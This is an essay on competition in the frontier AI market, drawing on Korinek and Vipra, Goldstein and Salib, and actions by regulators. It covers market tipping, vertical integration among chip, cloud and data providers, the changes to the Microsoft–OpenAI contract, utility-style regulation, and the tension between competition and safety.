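If the intelligence loop already dominated competition, the leader's advantage would grow with each release and no other firm would overtake it. The public evidence so far suggests otherwise. Goldstein and Salib count four labs that have plausibly had the best model at some time in the past two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Egan and colleagues also find that the capabilities of frontier models have converged.

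The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers at the economic frontier rose from two to eight in three years, with newcomers from both the United States and China. This frontier accounts for both quality and price, so a developer can presumably reach it with a cheap model that is some way behind the best. The increase is therefore better evidence of competition across the whole market than at the top. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

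OpenAI's early lead in users didn't keep Anthropic from growing. At the end of 2023, Anthropic was too small to have its own entry in the spending figures that Korinek and Vipra used. In March 2026, OpenAI's revenue passed $25 billion a year, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite, and Anthropic was catching up. By the third quarter, Anthropic's sales were running at about $67 billion a year. These two revenue figures are from different dates, so they don't establish which firm was ahead.

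Entering the frontier market is easier than staying at the top of it. xAI rose quickly, helped by its close ties to the social network X, but Goldstein and Salib now include it among the frontier labs only with a "maybe". They put developers of open models, which anyone can download, about six months behind the frontier. The Google engineer who argued in the leaked 2023 memo that no lab had lasting protection was largely right about models at that level, but less so about the frontier, where only a few very well-funded labs compete.

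None of this rules out the intelligence loop. Rankings compare released models, whereas the loop runs on the models that labs use internally. A lab could keep its strongest model for research and appear level with its rivals until it released the result. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether one lab is gaining a lead either, because it measures how much work AI does, not how much sooner the next model arrives. If every lab speeds up equally, none gains a lead. A better test would compare how long each lab takes to make similar gains with and without its internal models, but only the labs have those records.

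### Remedies against tipping

Korinek and Vipra propose different remedies for the different forces that could tip the market. They suggest countering data feedback loops with public datasets, access to training data for every developer and, in some cases, compulsory data sharing. Compulsory sharing clashes with privacy law, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the transfer of personal data between firms. These restrictions protect users, but they may also shield the companies that already hold the most data from competition.

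They propose two ways around the conflict. Regulators could make companies keep certain data in silos, so that a cloud provider, for example, couldn't train its own models on them. This would shrink the leader's advantage without giving rivals any data. Developers could also use federated learning, which trains a model on data held in many places without copying them to a central store. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, opposes new data rules and argues that existing antitrust law is adequate. If user data matters as little as Goldstein and Salib believe, compulsory sharing would put privacy at risk for a small gain in competition. Public datasets carry less of that risk and would help newcomers in any case.

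Korinek and Vipra suggest countering customer inertia with common standards for the interfaces through which business software sends requests to a model. A company could then change suppliers without rewriting its software. They also favour services that offer several labs' models for one flat fee, because having to subscribe to each separately discourages people from trying more than one. Consumers already switch often, so these measures would help businesses most. The measures would not slow a lab that was pulling ahead through better research, and might bring it customers sooner.

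To address the intelligence loop, Korinek and Vipra propose compulsory disclosure of research results and quick access for outsiders to the leading labs' best tools. Labs published their model designs quite freely before ChatGPT, so disclosure would partly restore an old norm. But a rival that knows the design still needs the chips to use it, and a lab that must publish its discoveries has less reason to fund research. Goldstein and Salib's case for tolerating some market power applies here too.

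Outside access addresses the cause most directly, since it would let rivals do research with the leader's own model. It is also the hardest remedy to enforce. A regulator would have to know which models a lab uses internally and decide how soon others may use them. In the fastest case in the table above, a six-month delay would leave outsiders more than one and a half generations behind. The leader would also have to find computing capacity for its competitors.

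Open release lets others use a model without negotiating access. Once a model is trained, each additional copy costs the developer almost nothing, so Korinek and Vipra regard a price of zero as ideal for consumers. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earned its money from advertising and was too far behind to charge for the model. A leader that can sell its model has an incentive to keep it closed, so voluntary open releases will tend to come from followers. These releases can keep the market behind the frontier competitive but are unlikely to stop a leader from pulling away. A rule forcing the leader to publish its best model would conflict with the safety limits that Korinek and Vipra accept.

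Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. Waiting does little harm if the market tips slowly and regulators can respond once a lead begins to widen. With a strong intelligence loop, regulators might have only a few months to respond, and the first sign of a widening lead might be a model that the lab had not released.

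## Vertical integration and the proposed regulation

A large technology company could extend its existing market power into AI by owning a lab or binding one by contract, even if no lab pulls ahead through its own research. Korinek and Vipra treat this vertical integration, the joining of successive stages of production, as the second main risk to competition, after tipping. A lab can integrate upstream with suppliers of computing power or data, or downstream with the products through which people use its models.

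### Chips, clouds and data

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and trains its models on them, so it depends less on Nvidia than other labs do. By 2024 Amazon and Microsoft were developing chips too, and Nvidia had begun to offer its own foundation models.

Other labs integrated through contracts. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for both training and serving customers, and Google Cloud was Anthropic's preferred provider. To make the cloud market more competitive, Nvidia gave CoreWeave, a new cloud company, preferential access to its chips. Microsoft then signed a deal with CoreWeave to obtain Nvidia's latest chips for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek concluded that Nvidia's help had only moved the incentive for integration further up the supply chain.

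Their main worry is foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or a route to customers that they need. Suppose a cloud company owns a lab, and a rival lab asks to rent its chips. A standard calculation in merger cases, which Korinek and Vipra don't use, shows when it would gain by refusing:

$$d \cdot m > u$$

Suppose a cloud provider with its own AI lab refuses to sell computing to a rival lab. For each customer the rival loses, the provider gives up a profit of u on computing. A share d of those customers moves to the provider's lab, which makes a profit of m on each. Refusal is profitable only when d exceeds u/m, which is 37.5% if u is $3 a month and m is $8. With four similar labs, about a third of the lost customers would go to each of the remaining three, so refusal would lose money. It would also fail if the rival could rent chips elsewhere.

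During a chip shortage, however, the cloud company can turn a rival away and sell the same capacity to someone else, so u falls to almost zero. Vipra and Korinek were concerned about exclusive contracts partly because they saw shortages of cloud servers in 2023. The cloud company can also put the rival at a disadvantage without refusing outright, by offering it older chips or a later delivery date.

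Data works in a similar way. Google trains models on material from YouTube, Meta on material from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on posts from X. Technology companies with a lot of data are also blocking the programs other labs use to collect it. A platform that blocks a rival gives up only the licence fee the rival might have paid.

### Office software, app stores and early access

Downstream, Microsoft and Google have built their models into the office software that many companies already use. In 2023 Microsoft charged $30 per user per month for its Copilot assistant, and Google planned to charge businesses the same for its own. Vipra and Korinek called this "a potential harbinger of an emerging duopoly". They also compared building assistants into office software to Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows 95, though they granted that adding an assistant may simply improve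 a word processor.

Bundling forecloses rivals by taking away customers. A business that already has an assistant in its email and documents has less reason to pay for another, even if it is slightly better. An independent lab that loses these customers has fewer sales over which to spread its training costs, and may fall behind or leave the market. The bundling company can then raise its price.

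An app store also lets a lab influence which services its users see. In 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to other companies' services, for example to order groceries. That November it launched custom versions of ChatGPT, and customers created more than 100,000 within a year. If ChatGPT chooses which grocers to show, OpenAI can favour a partner or its own service, and users may not notice.

OpenAI also gave a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, access to GPT-4 before its release, so their competitors had to start building later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier invested in Stripe, and critics accused OpenAI of cronyism.

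### What integration can save

Korinek and Vipra concede that integration can benefit customers. Its best-known advantage is that it removes a double markup. Suppose one cloud company and one lab each have a monopoly, computing costs $20 per subscriber, and the number of subscribers is 100 minus the price in dollars. As separate firms, the cloud company charges the lab $60 per subscriber and the lab charges subscribers $80, so 20 people subscribe. A merged firm charges subscribers $60, so 40 people subscribe, and combined profit rises from $1,200 to $1,600.

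Removing a second markup through a merger helps most when both firms have market power. If competition already keeps labs' prices close to their costs, a merger has little markup to remove. The benefit is therefore small in the market that Korinek and Vipra described in 2024, but would be large if the monopoly they feared emerged.

Integration also reduces hold-up. A cloud company that builds a data centre to suit one lab can't easily use it for anything else, so the lab could demand a lower price once it is built. The cloud company may foresee this and not build. Common ownership removes this conflict, and a long contract can too. Korinek and Vipra add that an integrated firm spends less on negotiation and has more control over quality.

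### Microsoft loosens its hold on OpenAI

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra used Microsoft as an example of upstream leverage. Microsoft was developing models that competed with OpenAI's, so they thought it could use its exclusive cloud contract to "strangle OpenAI". The two companies have since rewritten the contract three times.

| Agreement | Where OpenAI can obtain computing | Where OpenAI can sell | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
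|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declines to supply new capacity | API only on Azure | Use in its own products, to 2030 |
| October 2025 | Anywhere, but OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services | API products only on Azure, with a few exceptions; other products on any cloud | Exclusive until AGI; models and products to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Microsoft as primary cloud partner | Any cloud, normally Azure first | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

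An API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) announced the first change, from exclusivity to a right of first refusal. In October, OpenAI (2025) announced the end of that right, along with Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. The April terms, published by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft, let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. OpenAI must still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds by April.

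Microsoft would now lose a great deal by harming OpenAI, so u in the foreclosure formula is very large. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) estimates was perhaps 70% of its AI revenue. In the following quarter, OpenAI brought it another $10 billion, or 11% of its total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

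Exclusive ties between cloud companies and AI labs have given way to overlapping ones. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and Mistral, and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own. Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when it announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In April it announced another $5 billion for Anthropic, which promised in return to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. These arrangements make it harder for one cloud company to cut off a lab. But a company with shares in two rival labs gains little when they undercut each other, so overlapping investments may weaken competition in a way that exclusive contracts did not.

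### The two-part strategy of 2023

Vipra and Korinek proposed keeping the market open to newcomers while regulating the leading models somewhat like public utilities.

The first part of the proposal relies mostly on antitrust law. Authorities would examine how a merger affects the cost of inputs and whether it favours some downstream firms. They would also watch exclusive contracts and early access, because a company can gain control of a lab without buying it. Vipra and Korinek wanted authorities to have stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance, since a buyer can absorb a start-up's technology before a court undoes the deal. Cloud companies and labs would have to keep certain data separate, and limits on non-compete clauses would let engineers move to rivals, as they can in California.

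Below-cost pricing is harder to police. A predatory firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave, then raises prices. ChatGPT was free at launch, although Altman said each chat probably cost "single-digit cents" to run. But labs in an ordinary price war also charge very little, so low prices alone don't prove predation. Vipra and Korinek suggested that regulators start by regularly collecting cost data from the labs.

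If all this failed, governments could break companies up, as the US did with the telephone company AT&T. One version would bar investors in frontier labs from investing in computing power or in downstream businesses such as search. Another would prevent labs from exclusively controlling training data, and a third would stop companies from using certain kinds of AI research commercially.

The second part covers what competition might fail to provide. Labs would have to meet minimum standards for safety, privacy and reliability, submit to audits, and disclose a model's basic design and test results. They would have to serve similar customers on similar terms, as US electricity suppliers must. Governments might also require a licence, which they could revoke if a model caused certain harms. Borrowing from banking rules that make large banks hold capital in proportion to their risks, Vipra and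 Korinek suggested that frontier labs could have to invest in safety research in proportion to theirs. They reasoned that many industries might come to depend on one model, so a single error could spread through all of them.

### Why price caps would be difficult

Vipra and Korinek discussed price caps but doubted that they would work. A regulator may not know a lab's true costs, and a lab that may only charge its costs plus a fixed return has little reason to reduce those costs. The lab invests too much if the permitted return is too high, and invests too little or lets quality decline if political pressure pushes the cap too low.

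Costs also change faster than regulators usually act. Korinek and Vipra reported that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. After such a drop, a price cap set at an original cost of $10 per million tokens would be 12.5 times the new cost of $0.80. A per-token cap would also do little to limit the price of a finished task, because agents can use many tokens.

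### What the authors kept in 2024

The 2024 version drops price caps, licences and break-ups. It keeps non-discrimination rules, stronger merger powers and data silos, and the idea that advanced models may come to resemble utilities. The omissions fit the weaker claim about natural monopoly, since a government has little reason to cap prices while four labs are undercutting one another. Competition also weakens the case for non-discrimination rules, because a customer refused by one lab can go to another. The rules would matter mainly for businesses that can't switch easily, or after the market has tipped.

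Korinek and Vipra also kept their demand for equal rules for AI and human providers. A teaching program, for example, should meet the same privacy standards as a school. They describe US hospitals where nurses can overrule an algorithm with a doctor's approval but risk punishment if the algorithm was right, so some nurses follow it even when they think it is wrong. Neutral liability rules would remove that pressure. In 2023 they admitted that such requirements could increase concentration, because large firms can bear compliance costs more easily, but thought sector rules might encourage specialised systems and so bring in more competitors.

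Korinek and Vipra's main concern about European law is timing. They point out that a company must meet the criteria for three years before the EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on it as a "gatekeeper", a large platform that many businesses depend on. In the fastest case of the intelligence feedback loop worked out earlier, a lab would finish almost five generations of models in that time. However, the Act lets the European Commission designate a firm earlier if it expects the firm to gain a lasting position soon. They also warn against rules so heavy that foreign labs stay away, since Google and Anthropic had already released some models late in Europe.

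### Competition and safety

Competition can make AI less safe. A lab that fears losing its lead may cut testing short or release a model too early, and a government can monitor two labs more easily than twenty. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be better than a breakneck race. Open models raise a related problem, since researchers had used Meta's published Llama model to design attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

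Korinek and Vipra also argued that concentration could be dangerous. A monopolist's profits would pay for larger models, and its buying power could force down the price of chips and talent, so capabilities might advance faster than under competition. It would also have more money to lobby. Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, would then weaken the safety standards that the second part of the strategy depends on.

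The two parts of the strategy conflict here. The threat of entry keeps prices down but may also lead a lab to neglect safety. Rules that bind every lab can set a minimum standard, but compliance adds to the fixed cost of entry. In the entry model used earlier, a market 100 times as large as the training cost supports nine labs. If compliance adds 20% to that cost, the same market supports eight. Established labs could therefore support strict rules both because they believe in them and because the rules keep rivals out.

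In 2024 Korinek and Vipra put safety first, writing that competition "may have to be sacrificed" if AI came to pose serious risks. But their discussion of safety in that version leaves out the earlier argument that concentration can speed up progress. If a monopolist would move faster than competing labs, giving up competition could make the danger worse. The argument for sacrificing competition is convincing only where a government can also make the remaining lab slow down.

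Labs could reduce the pressure by agreeing on safety measures, but competitors that coordinate may break antitrust law. Vipra and Korinek therefore asked authorities in 2023 to explain which safety agreements they would allow. They also warned that labs might agree to evaluate one another's models leniently.

Whether antitrust law allows AI companies to cooperate on safety became a legal dispute in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press covered the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*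 (2026). Most antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, which is close to what Vipra and Korinek had proposed.

### What authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required companies to hand over records for a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff found that the cloud companies had gained equity, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation and control. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud, which staff called "circular spending". Staff warned that the contracts could make it harder for labs to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive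 information for building competing models.

The study confirmed that the ties Korinek and Vipra described existed, but it didn't measure harm to competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by a second commissioner, supported publishing the study but told readers to skip the section on possible effects or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He objected that staff had looked at only three partnerships, and for less than a year.

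In July 2025, an inquiry for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Microsoft and Amazon in cloud computing (CMA, *Cloud services market investigation*). In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on the fees for moving data out of their clouds and on making services work together, Tech Policy Press reported. Two months later it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, and it is examining whether bundling and licensing terms make it harder for new AI companies to compete (Lagonsin 2026, *CMA opens Microsoft SMS probe over cloud & AI power*). The software includes Copilot (National Technology News, *CMA launches investigation into Microsoft software while AWS avoids designation*), so the case directly tests the concern about office software.

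The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose more about what their models can and can't do, much as Vipra and Korinek had suggested. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, come closest to their proposal to treat AI and human providers equally. An amendment has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

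The United States has come closest to licensing. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. Unlike the 2023 proposal, this arrangement sets no conditions on prices or service.

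No authority in the US, the UK or the EU has yet capped the price of a frontier model, broken up a lab or required a lab to spend more on safety as its risks increase.

### Utility rules or stronger antitrust

Utility regulation suits a stable technology with a supplier that customers can't avoid. Water pipes last for decades, whereas a leading model may be out of date within months. A regulator that fixes prices or designs could hold back a newcomer that would have replaced it. Ferguson warns that hasty regulation "could strangle this nascent technology in its cradle". He also thinks AI may be the most serious challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies, which heavy regulation could protect. The law firm Steptoe defends the CMA's voluntary approach by arguing that cloud computing has several major suppliers and no monopolist.

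These arguments are strong against price caps but much weaker against safety standards. Banks must hold capital even though customers can choose among many banks, because one bank's failure can harm people who never dealt with it. The same reasoning applies to AI models, whether or not their market is a natural monopoly.

Advocates of stronger antitrust worry more about acting too late. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published its study, said the partnerships could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" (FTC). By the time an authority can prove such harm, the start-ups may have closed. Voluntary promises are also easy to abandon. Macfarlanes asks in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* whether the CMA is making too little use of its new powers. Separating cloud providers from AI labs would remove the incentive to shut out rivals,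 so authorities would no longer need to examine every contract.

Separation would also remove a major source of money for independent labs. The three partnerships in the FTC study had brought OpenAI and Anthropic about $24 billion, much of which they spent on computing they might not otherwise have afforded. Vipra and Korinek's break-up rule could also apply to Google, because its parent company owns both a frontier lab and a cloud. A milder ban on only new investments in outside labs would leave Google's combination of chips, cloud, lab and office software intact while its independent rivals lost their backers.
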